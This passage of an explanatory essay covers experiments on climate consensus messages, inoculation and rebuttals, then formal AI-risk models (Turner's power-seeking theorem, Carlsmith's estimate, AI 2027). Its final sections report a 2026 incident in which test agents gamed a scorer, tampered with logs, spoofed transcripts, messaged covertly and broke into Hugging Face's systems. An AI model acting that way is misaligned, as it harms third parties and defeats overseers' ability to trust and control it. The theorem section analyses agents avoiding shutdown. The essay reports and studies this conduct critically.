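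These experiments differ most from public life in that almost nobody in them argues back. A participant reads the forecast of one to seven feet once, from a neutral source, and then answers questions. Outside the laboratory, an opponent of climate policy can quote only the "one foot", or tell people every week for ten years that scientists admit they don't know. Tobacco companies did their damage through that kind of repetition. Except where Kreps and Kriner included critical governors, these experiments measure how much a scientist loses by being candid before anyone has tried to exploit that candor.

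## Experiments on consensus messages, advance warnings and rebuttals

A scientist who expects opponents to exploit her uncertainty can tell people how many of her colleagues accept the finding, which is called a consensus message. She can also warn people about a misleading argument and show how it works before they encounter it, which is called inoculation. Or she can wait until someone makes the argument and then rebut it. Psychologists have tested all three methods, mostly on climate change and vaccines.

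### The gateway belief model

Many people underestimate how far climate scientists agree. In an experiment reported by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, American participants guessed on average that 67% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. The true figure is at least 97%.

According to the gateway belief model, correcting people's guess about how many experts agree raises their estimate of that agreement. Since they treat agreement among experts as a sign that the experts are right, they become more convinced that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and they worry more. Both changes then make them more willing to support action. In this model, the message affects their support only through these earlier steps.

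Most of the 1,104 participants saw some version of the 97% figure, such as a sentence or a pie chart, and a control group did not. The message raised estimates of agreement by 12.8 points out of 100. The later steps were much weaker. Van der Linden and colleagues published a coefficient for each link in the chain, and multiplying these along every path gives the gain that the model implies at each step:

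- Belief that climate change is happening: 12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5 points
- Belief that humans cause it: 12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.9 points
- Worry: (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.5 × 0.07) + (1.9 × 0.13) ≈ 1.25 points
- Support for action: (1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.25 × 0.19) ≈ 0.5 points

A gain of nearly 13 points in perceived agreement thus corresponds to a gain of half a point in support. By the same arithmetic, raising the average guess from 67% to 97% would add only about 1.2 points to support. The paper also reports that support rose by 1.69 points, but that figure compares the whole sample's answers before and after the message, so it may include changes that the message did not cause.

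Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalyzed the data and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He argues that a badly specified statistical model had hidden this. An effect of half a point would be very hard to detect in a study of this size, so his result does not show that the effect is zero. The later steps have a deeper problem, because the researchers randomized only who saw the message, not whose estimate of agreement rose. People who raised their estimates may also have been readier to change their other answers, for instance because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

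With more data, it now looks likely that consensus messages have some effect on support for action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (Rode, Remshard and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that the consensus message increased belief, worry and support for action. Combining studies makes small effects easier to detect, so this finding doesn't mean the effect is large.

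### A test in 27 countries

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States, but *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) recruited 10,527 people across six continents. Participants guessed how many climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and then read one of three randomly assigned messages. Some read that 97% agree. Others read this and also that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day. After reading a paragraph about the film *Dune 2* as a distraction, everyone guessed again and gave their own views on climate change.

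| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The effects shrink in the order that the gateway model predicts. The effect on support, the last of these, has an interval from −0.03 to 0.08, which Većkalov and colleagues count as weak evidence against any direct effect. This need not contradict Rode and colleagues. If support in the 2015 experiment had a standard deviation of 20 points, the half point calculated above would be 0.025 standard deviations, close to the 27-country estimate. Both results are consistent with a real effect that is too small to matter much after a single message.

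The samples may have made the message look weaker than it is. Researchers recruited participants largely through social media, and 68% had a university degree. Their first estimates of scientific agreement averaged about 85%, which left only 12 points to correct. But *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in Germany, one with a representative sample, in which the message also improved estimates of agreement without shifting other attitudes to climate change.

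Većkalov and colleagues found no sign that consensus messages antagonize people who distrust scientists, which is a common worry about them. People on the political right and people with little trust in climate scientists corrected their guesses by more than others did, because their first guesses were further off. Among people with the same first guess, however, those on the left corrected theirs by more.

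Adding the 88% figure had no further effect on people's belief in a crisis, their worry or their support. They had already guessed about 84%, so they learned little from it. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade. This is supported by an experiment that Logemann and colleagues describe, in which people who learned that 80% of scientists agreed were less supportive of environmental policy than people who learned that 98% did. Publicizing a moderate majority can therefore draw attention to the dissenters.

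Consensus messages are a good way to correct false beliefs about what scientists think, but a poor way to win support for a policy. Someone can accept that humans are warming the planet and still think that a carbon tax costs too much.

A consensus message may have more effect when the experts agree on something closer to the decision itself. In a 2022 *Nature* study, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found that 90% of doctors in the Czech Republic trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. They gave the true figure to a random half of a survey panel of about 2,100 people. Over the following nine months, vaccination in that group was about four percentage points higher than in the rest. The misperception was far larger than in the 27-country test, and people who changed their minds could act on it by making an appointment.

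### What agreement suggests about the scientists

Agreement of 97% is also evidence about the people who agree. They may agree because they are good at finding the truth, or because they would say the same thing whatever the evidence showed. An invented example shows how a reasonable listener might weigh these explanations.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and sees a 20% chance that the field is a herd, whose members would reach 97% agreement on the claim whether or not it is true. If the field is not a herd, it has a 50% chance of reaching 97% agreement when the claim is true and no chance when it is false. Hearing that 97% agree should raise her confidence in the claim from 50% to 75%. It should also raise her suspicion of a herd from 20% to 50%, because a herd is more likely to reach that level of agreement. A second listener who also began 50% confident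 in the claim, but with a 60% suspicion of a herd, would end up only 57% confident. Both reason correctly from the same figure, but they end 18 percentage points apart because they began with different opinions of the scientists.

*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports this mixture of reactions in a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans. Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that human-caused climate change was real. At each level, they rated how likely it was that the scientists who agreed were right, and how skilled and how biased those scientists were. Among the 847 participants who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief in climate change by an average of 0.24 points, the scientists' perceived skill by 0.15 and their perceived bias by 0.11.

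These inferences about the scientists accounted for 45% of the effect on belief in the main sample, and inferences about their skill mattered most. The share was 40% and 9% in two other samples, so it is very uncertain.

For about a quarter of the participants, more agreement lowered belief on average. When the imagined figure rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of them became less convinced. Perhaps they found near-unanimity suspicious, but many of these drops may be noise, because the average trend implies a rise in belief of only half a point for a two-point step, and people who move a slider five times in a row are not that precise. Participants also compared several imaginary figures, while a real audience usually hears only one.

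Orchinik and colleagues gave some of the other participants a paragraph about the long history of climate science, which raised belief in climate change by a further 2.4 points and made the scientists seem more skilled. Another paragraph, about how scientific institutions guard against bias, had little effect on how biased people thought the scientists were. A communicator who wants the 97% figure to persuade people may do better to explain how climate scientists came to know what they know.

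### Warning people in advance

Opponents also use numbers, as in the widely used Oregon petition, a website that claims 31,487 American scientists, including 9,029 with PhDs, have rejected man-made climate change. Logemann and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 392 people saw the petition and 363 solved a word puzzle instead. The petition group then estimated the agreement among climate scientists at 63%, compared with 72% in the puzzle group. Their support for action was also lower, at 5.24 out of 7 against 5.44. This difference is about 0.12 standard deviations, several times the gain from the consensus message in 27 countries. The two studies differ in many ways, but the comparison gives no reason to expect a consensus message to outweigh persuasive misinformation.

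In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build up resistance to persuasion as they do to a virus, through exposure to a weakened form of it. An inoculation usually combines a warning that somebody may try to mislead you with an explanation of why the misleading argument is wrong.

Sander van der Linden and three colleagues also tested these parts in the experiment with the word puzzle, published in 2017. The 97% message on its own raised estimates of agreement by about 20 points, but the gain disappeared when people also saw the petition. A short warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the gain, and adding a detailed refutation to the warning preserved about two thirds. People read in the refutation that the names on the petition included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer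 than 1% of the signatories had any background in climate science.

This was an easy test in one respect, because the refutation addressed the same petition that participants were about to see. In public life, nobody can refute every misleading claim in advance, so John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tried explaining the misleading technique instead, in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017). Their first experiment concerned false balance, in which a news story gives a few dissenting scientists as much space as the mainstream. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, cite earlier evidence that such stories reduce perceived agreement among scientists. Cook and his colleagues also found this effect, especially among supporters of free markets, but not among people who had first read an explanation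 of how false balance misleads.

Their second experiment used the petition. The inoculation described how tobacco companies had used fake experts, and included an old cigarette advertisement that boasted of the approval of more than 20,000 physicians. It did not discuss the petition. Among people who did not receive the inoculation, the petition made supporters of free markets less convinced of human-caused warming and opponents more convinced. The inoculation largely prevented this polarization. People had apparently learned to recognize the technique from the tobacco example and then noticed it in the petition, which is useful when you can't predict the next misleading claim.

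Later results have been weaker. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023), Tobia Spampatti and three colleagues tested six kinds of inoculation on 6,816 people. Participants then read a series of real misleading statements about climate science and policy. These statements lowered their belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and worsened their feelings about climate action by 0.33. None of the inoculations gave much protection.

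This is a serious setback for the general claim that inoculation works, but less so for the version that Cook and his colleagues tested. Spampatti's inoculations appealed to such things as the scientific consensus, trust in scientists, the moral importance of climate action and positive emotions. Learning that scientists are trustworthy, for example, does not teach people how a particular argument misleads. Participants also faced many different claims in a row, as people do online, while most earlier experiments used one.

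*Fighting fire with fire* (2025) tested advance warnings against conspiracy theories about climate change, including a warning that the theories may themselves be part of a plausible conspiracy. The groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of scientific agreement or their intentions to cut their carbon footprint. Even the group that read the conspiracy theories without a warning did not differ from the control group, so there was no measurable harm to these two outcomes for a warning to prevent.

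Inoculation also wears off. In five experiments with 11,759 people, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that inoculation by text or video could protect people for a month, while the effect of online games faded sooner. Reminders helped, apparently because the protection lasts only as long as people remember the lesson.

Teaching people to expect manipulation may also make them distrust everything. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed experiments with inoculation games and concluded that players had become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. A more recent meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments, led by Almog Simchon, concluded instead that people get better at telling reliable news from unreliable news. Van der Linden, who has done much to promote inoculation, is one of its authors. The disagreement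 matters for science because companies that manufacture doubt would benefit if the public rejected true and false claims alike.

### Answering a skeptic in public

People often hear a misleading argument before any warning about it. In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019), Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested how to respond in that case. In six experiments, 1,773 participants followed a discussion in which someone argued against a scientific finding, usually about vaccination. In some versions nobody replied. In others, a defender of the science corrected the facts, exposed the technique behind the argument, or did both.

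The techniques came from a list of five that people who reject scientific findings often use: fake experts, selective evidence, false logic, conspiracy theories and impossible expectations. Impossible expectations are demands for a certainty that no science can provide. If a critic says that nobody should take a vaccine until it is 100% safe, a factual reply would describe the vaccine's safety record. A reply about technique would point out that no medicine is 100% safe, so anyone who applied this standard consistently could never take an aspirin. Pence's demand for proof of evolution and the tobacco companies' ever-rising standard of proof were also impossible expectations.

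The damage to people's attitudes and their intentions to get vaccinated was greatest when no one replied. Correcting the facts and exposing the technique each reduced the damage, but doing both was no better than doing one. The replies did not backfire, even among American conservatives, but they did not fully undo the damage, so Schmid and Betsch advise scientists to join such a discussion unless their refusal would cause the organizers to cancel it.

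Speakers can learn to expose the five techniques more easily than they can learn enough about vaccines to correct every false claim. But telling listeners only that an argument is bad teaches them nothing about the vaccine. The experiments measured attitudes immediately after one short exchange, and they don't show what happens when the critic replies.

### Preconditions

A consensus message requires expert agreement on the specific claim in dispute. The 97% figure comes from reviews of published research and covers only agreement that human-caused climate change is happening. The 88% figure comes from a survey of authors of the UN climate panel's reports, although the message in the 27-country test attributed it to "climate scientists" in general. That was a small exaggeration, but a critic could fairly object to it. Where experts are divided, as they are over catastrophic AI risk, an honest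 message would have to report the division.

The experts must also have reached their views somewhat independently. A thousand scientists who all rely on one flawed dataset provide little more evidence than one scientist would, and the herd's perfect agreement in the invented example provided none.

A defender can correct a critic's factual claims only when the facts that contradict them are well enough established. The defenders in Schmid and Betsch's experiments could therefore use this method, but a defender of string theory would lack the facts to do so.

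Inoculation and technique rebuttal are honest only if the argument they target is misleading, and the psychology behind them doesn't guarantee that it is. McGuire's early experiments protected beliefs that almost everyone shared, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, but the method should work just as well on a false belief. A cigarette company could have warned its customers that campaigners would try to scare them with statistics, and shown them how a correlation can mislead. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing claims they already know to be wrong, but people who use the method in a live dispute can't assume they have chosen correctly.

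The label "impossible expectations" is especially tempting to misuse, because almost any request for more evidence can sound like a demand for certainty. One way to check is to ask the skeptic what evidence would be enough. Drug companies have run trials with 30,000 volunteers before selling a vaccine, so a skeptic who wants such a trial is asking for something achievable, whereas no one could ever guarantee that a vaccine will never harm anybody. A harder case is the person who wants evidence that scientists could obtain, but only after the decision is due. Calling that expectation impossible would be unfair, and the right reply is to discuss the consequences of waiting.

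Rightly accusing someone of demanding impossible proof does not settle whether the claim they doubt is true. In 1998, American regulators approved a new vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. If a parent had refused it until someone proved it perfectly safe, a doctor could rightly have said that the parent was demanding the impossible. But the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine a year later because it had occasionally caused a dangerous blockage of the bowel.

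## What formal models of AI catastrophe assume and show

Researchers can't run a trial of an AI catastrophe as they can of a vaccine, so those who worry about one have built formal models. Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a theorem about agents that plan perfectly. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate the risk. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses humans within a few years, uses a computer simulation. "Unproven" means something different for each of these. The theorem, for example, is proven, but whether it applies to any real AI system is an open question.

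### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

Some AI researchers have long argued that a capable agent would gather resources and avoid shutdown whatever its final goal, because both help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence. Skeptics reply that these researchers are projecting human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) showed that the claim can hold without such instincts.

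The model is a simplified world called a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite number of states. The agent always knows which state it is in. The agent's goal is a list of numbers called rewards, one for each state, and it always chooses the actions that earn the most reward over time. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. When γ is near 0, only the next reward matters, and as it approaches 1, the long run matters most.

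Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or move to a hub, from which it can go on to any one of three end states and stay there. Write S for the reward of being shut down, H for the reward at the hub, and A, B and C for the rewards of the three end states. If we add up the discounted rewards along each route and simplify, the hub is the better choice whenever

(1 − γ) × H + γ × (the largest of A, B and C) > S

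When γ is close to 1, the hub's own reward hardly counts, and the agent is in effect choosing among four final outcomes. If S, A, B and C are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, there are no ties and each is equally likely to be the largest. Shutdown is therefore best one time in four, and the hub is best the other three times. With 99 end states beyond the hub, shutdown would be best one time in a hundred.

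The result depends on the agent's patience. If the discount factor γ is 0, only S and H matter, and if H comes from the same distribution, shutdown is best half the time. Turner makes the same point on his blog, TurnTrout, with a game about candy, chocolate and hugs. He also discusses a tic-tac-toe position where one move continues the game and the others end it. For a patient agent with random goals, continuing is best 50% of the time, and each of the other moves is best 10% of the time.

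Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it by the average reward an agent can expect if it acts optimally. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a patient agent can expect 1/2 after shutdown and 3/4 at the hub. Going to the hub therefore counts as seeking power in their sense, and it is also usually the best move.

In the theorem, "most goals" means most rearrangements of a given set of rewards, so the result does not require anyone to draw goals at random. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 10, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. In the other 18, a patient agent should go to the hub. The general proof uses the same kind of swapping. Whenever a goal favors the side with fewer options, exchanging some of the rewards produces a goal that favors the side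 with more. In the video game Pac-Man, an immediate death leads to one final state and survival leads to thousands, so most reward functions favor staying alive, even if they have nothing to do with the game's score.

Turner and colleagues use a counterexample to show that optimal agents do not seek power by definition. In their example, an agent can take a detour that keeps three end states open or a direct route that keeps two of them open. The detour gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of goals.

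The main objection to applying the theorem is that companies don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. A designer could set the reward for shutdown at 2 and keep every other reward below 1, and the agent would always shut down. The theorem allows for this, since such goals are among the six in 24. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also note that learned behavior is rarely optimal and that real-world agents rarely see everything relevant. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power.

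Turner later raised a more basic objection, that the theorem assumes the reward function is the agent's goal. He argues that in training, the reward mainly determines how strongly each example changes the network, which leaves open what the trained network will pursue. In May 2023 he added a warning to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) says that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems.

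A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, had already dropped the assumption of perfect planning. In it, Turner and Tadepalli considered agents whose decisions range from optimal to random, including agents that learn from experience. But Turner now describes both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments", because counting possible goals doesn't show which ones training will produce.

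Turner's reversal does not show that trained systems are safe. A critic replied under the 2024 post that engineers design reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in question, to maximize reward. If a system would be dangerous when training worked perfectly, the critic argued, we can't count on flaws in the training to make it safe. Turner's reassurance also covered only language models that are lightly adjusted after their initial training. When a commenter asked about long training to pursue outcomes across many situations, Turner agreed that it could be "a very bad idea" and might well produce an agent with broad goals.

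Philosophers have examined how much of the argument holds. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to using such theorems as evidence of an existential threat. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because one cannot always say which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. He considers it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, but nobody can yet observe such agents.

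A careful public summary of the theorem would be that, in simplified worlds, an agent that plans perfectly and cares about the long run would do better by avoiding shutdown under most possible goals. The theorem does not show how often AI companies will build systems with such goals.

### Six probabilities

Carlsmith addresses that question directly, using judgment rather than proof, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (first made public in April 2021; current version 2022). He doesn't assume that AI systems maximize a reward or any other fixed quantity, so the report doesn't depend on Turner's theorem. He also doesn't emphasize a sudden leap in AI abilities or a single company or machine dominating the world. He divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones have happened.

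| Step | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 0.65 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 0.80 | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but are still attractive to use | 0.40 | 21% |
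| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars | 0.65 | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 5.1% |

The result depends on estimates that Carlsmith calls rough subjective credences. Lowering each of them by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising each by ten, with the last capped at 100%, gives 12.7%. Yet few people could say whether the chance of a step is 40% or 50%. The total is most sensitive to the third and fifth steps because their estimates are lowest. Raising either one alone from 40% to 50% increases the total to 6.4%, whereas making the last step certain increases it only to 5.4%.

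In May 2022 Carlsmith reported that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The original figure was unstable, and critics could take the change as a sign that it was also unreliable. But the new figure is still inside the range that ten-point changes produce, and forecasters ought to revise their estimates when they learn something.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in ways that a range doesn't reveal. A cautious person may hesitate to give any step more than 80%. Six steps at 80% come to 26%, and ten come to 11%, so such a person can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Some critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Later steps are also hard to estimate because one has to assume that the earlier ones have happened. For the fifth step, this means imagining a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Engineers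 in that world may be worse at controlling AI than we now expect, which would make the fifth step more likely, but governments may also be alarmed enough to make it less likely.

Errors in the six estimates may not cancel out either, and allowing for this raises the overall estimate. Someone who is too optimistic about engineers at the third step is probably too optimistic about them at the fifth. If the estimates are equally likely to be all ten points too high or all ten points too low, the correct product is either 1.6% or 12.7%. The average of the two is about 7%, which is more than the 5% that comes from multiplying the middle values.

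The method also hasn't produced agreement, even among reviewers who had read the same argument. Of those whose estimates Carlsmith collected, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, put the total probability at 65%, Tarsney at 3.5% and Thorstad at 0.00002%. But the six steps help reviewers see where they disagree, which is harder when each gives only a total.

Someone summarizing the report in public could say that one philosopher estimated the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%, and that other informed readers gave much higher and much lower figures. It would be wrong to say that "research shows a 5% risk". It would also be wrong to treat 5% as the total risk from AI, because Carlsmith set aside every other route to catastrophe.

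### The timelines model behind AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over the programming work at a leading AI company and speed up the development of their successors. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and accepted that adding detail makes any story less likely to come true. The story's timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

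The simulation estimates only when AI will be able to do the work of the best programmers at an AI company. The rest of the story depends on other arguments. One version of the simulation starts from the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system has a horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The modelers chose ranges for the current horizon, the horizon a superhuman programmer would need, the time the horizon takes to double, and how much AI would speed up its own development. The program repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates a date from each draw, producing a spread of dates.

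The most disputed assumption was that growth might accelerate. In one setting, which Lifland gave a 45% probability, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next two take 4.5 and 4.05 months, and infinitely many doublings take only 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever it was at the start. The table shows how long an AI system would need to reach a horizon of 128 hours, a little over three working weeks.

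| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed (rounded) | Every doubling takes five months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 7 | 35 months | 26 months |
| One second | 19 | 95 months | 43 months |
| A millionth of a second | 39 | 195 months | 49 months |

In the last column, a system that can do only a millionth of a second of human work is less than two years behind one that can do an hour of it. Such a forecast depends very little on the fact that today's systems can do an hour of work rather than a millionth of a second.

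The accelerating curve was a main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. titotal went through roughly 300 lines of code and also objected that the curve fitted past data poorly. Lifland released an improved model while titotal was finishing the article, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that largely accepts the critique, defends using imperfect models to make practical decisions. Its author had separately set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code.

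Later doublings could well be easier, because a person who can manage a one-month project may need few new skills to manage a two-month one. This is a reason to expect doubling times to shorten at some point, but not a reason to choose 10% or to expect the shortening to begin now.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They still held that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they said the critique would not move their median forecast much, but they later added that it might. They also defended publishing a flawed model, arguing that it lets other people see where the estimates come from and criticize them. The critique supports this argument, since an outsider could find the faults only because the equations and code were public.

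In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced the model with one that put the full automation of coding about three years later than before. The date moved mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) puts progress on quantitative measures in 2025 at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. If that ratio held, a milestone the scenario placed two years ahead would arrive after about three years and one month.

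The 65% is an average of very different measures. The forecast for how much AI speeds up research scored especially badly. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, this was mostly because they had changed their minds about the absolute size of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project admits that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. AI companies' revenue, however, has exceeded the scenario's forecast. Future grading may be harder, because METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

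The revisions are fair evidence against the original dates, but they don't show that the event will never happen. A three-year delay might matter little to a government that needs ten years to prepare. A careful summary would explain that the simulation forecasts a capability rather than a catastrophe, give the latest range of dates, and mention that progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted.

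### What the Hugging Face incident confirms

The evidence so far has been reasoning, judgment and extrapolation. Until recently, there was little observed behavior to draw on. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks. In a well-known case, a program trained on a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. But the review found no public example of a system seeking power against its makers' wishes.

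In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' actions. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

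METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Earlier, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and then worked together for days to make the scorer accept the cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs.

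This is strong evidence for a modest version of instrumental convergence. Nobody had asked the agents to communicate, hide evidence or break into a company, but each of these could help them get a good score. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an article by one of the investigators, similarly suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found such actions useful. Since July 2026, there has been clear evidence that AI agents take harmful, unauthorized steps in practice, not only in thought experiments.

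The incident is weaker evidence for the larger claims. According to METR, the agents were trying to get a good score on a test, and nothing in its account suggests that they were trying to gain lasting control over people. The incident also doesn't confirm Turner's claim about "most goals", because 1,200 agents from one company, working on one kind of task, don't represent the range of possible goals. It hardly affects the simulation's dates either, although the agents' ability to coordinate for days is relevant to how much work AI systems can do without people.

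Carlsmith's fourth step requires AI systems to do enormous damage, and this attack did not do that. The incident should still change some people's estimates of that step. Someone who put it at 1% because they believed AI systems don't act against their makers' wishes now needs a different reason to keep that estimate, while someone who put it at 65% probably expected incidents like this one to happen first and learned little from it.

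People's ability to correct such failures matters for the fifth step, and the evidence for that ability is mixed. The attack ended, and OpenAI strengthened its controls. But according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not recognize that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

We also don't know why the agents behaved this way. Turner's 2024 essay warns against treating two similar-looking failures as the same. He argues that the boat went in circles because its trainers had directly rewarded it for doing so, unlike a system that learns a goal in training and then wrongly pursues it elsewhere. The agents at OpenAI may have learned to cheat because earlier training had rewarded cheating, and if so, better training might fix the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent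 root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The account of the agents' motive also has weaknesses. The investigators had six days, they worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report, though METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An agent's written record is therefore not a fully reliable guide to what it did, and is even less reliable as a guide to why.

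### Comparison with evolution and climate physics

Biologists have tested evolution by predicting what they would find. Paleontologists expected to find a fish with limb-like fins in rocks about 375 million years old, so they searched rocks of that age and found *Tiktaalik* in 2004. Early climate projections, including those by ExxonMobil's scientists, have also matched later temperatures well.

AI 2027 is the only one of the AI models with a comparable record, which is short and mixed and doesn't test the part of the argument about catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also made bolder forecasts of test scores. It adds that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will come, because one thinks the tests are a poor measure of it. Similarly, someone could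 predict every score correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the systems.

Carlsmith's estimate is nearly impossible to test. If 2070 passes without a catastrophe, a forecaster who put the risk at 5% will have given that outcome a 95% probability, and one who put it at 0.1% will have given it 99.9%, so the result would barely favor one over the other. A catastrophe would favor the first forecaster by fifty to one, but there might be nobody left to compare them. Forecasters can do better by predicting smaller events before then, such as how often tested agents will resist instructions, and checking those predictions each year.

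Evolution and climate physics also rest on evidence from separate sources that could have contradicted each other. Fossils, anatomy and DNA support much the same account of whale evolution. Laboratory measurements, satellite readings and traces of ancient climates all support the finding that carbon dioxide warms the planet. The AI models can't corroborate each other to the same degree, because they address different questions and their makers come from a small community whose members read and review each other's work. If training reliably gave a capable system the goals its designers intended, Carlsmith's third step and the darker ending of AI 2027 would both fail. The Hugging Face incident is more independent evidence because it actually happened, and it gives some reason to doubt that training is so reliable.

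Experts also disagree much more about how dangerous AI is than about what causes climate change. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent saw a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Their expertise in building AI doesn't make them experts on forecasting its effects.

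Climate science was once in a similar position. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. Other scientists had serious objections, and it was fair to call his result unproven. Later measurements supported the mechanism but lowered the estimate. The planet warmed slowly enough for scientists to collect those measurements before most of the damage occurred, and it is uncertain whether researchers will be able to do the same with AI. The investigator who wrote for Planned Obsolescence calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

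## How AI risk models are dismissed and defended in public

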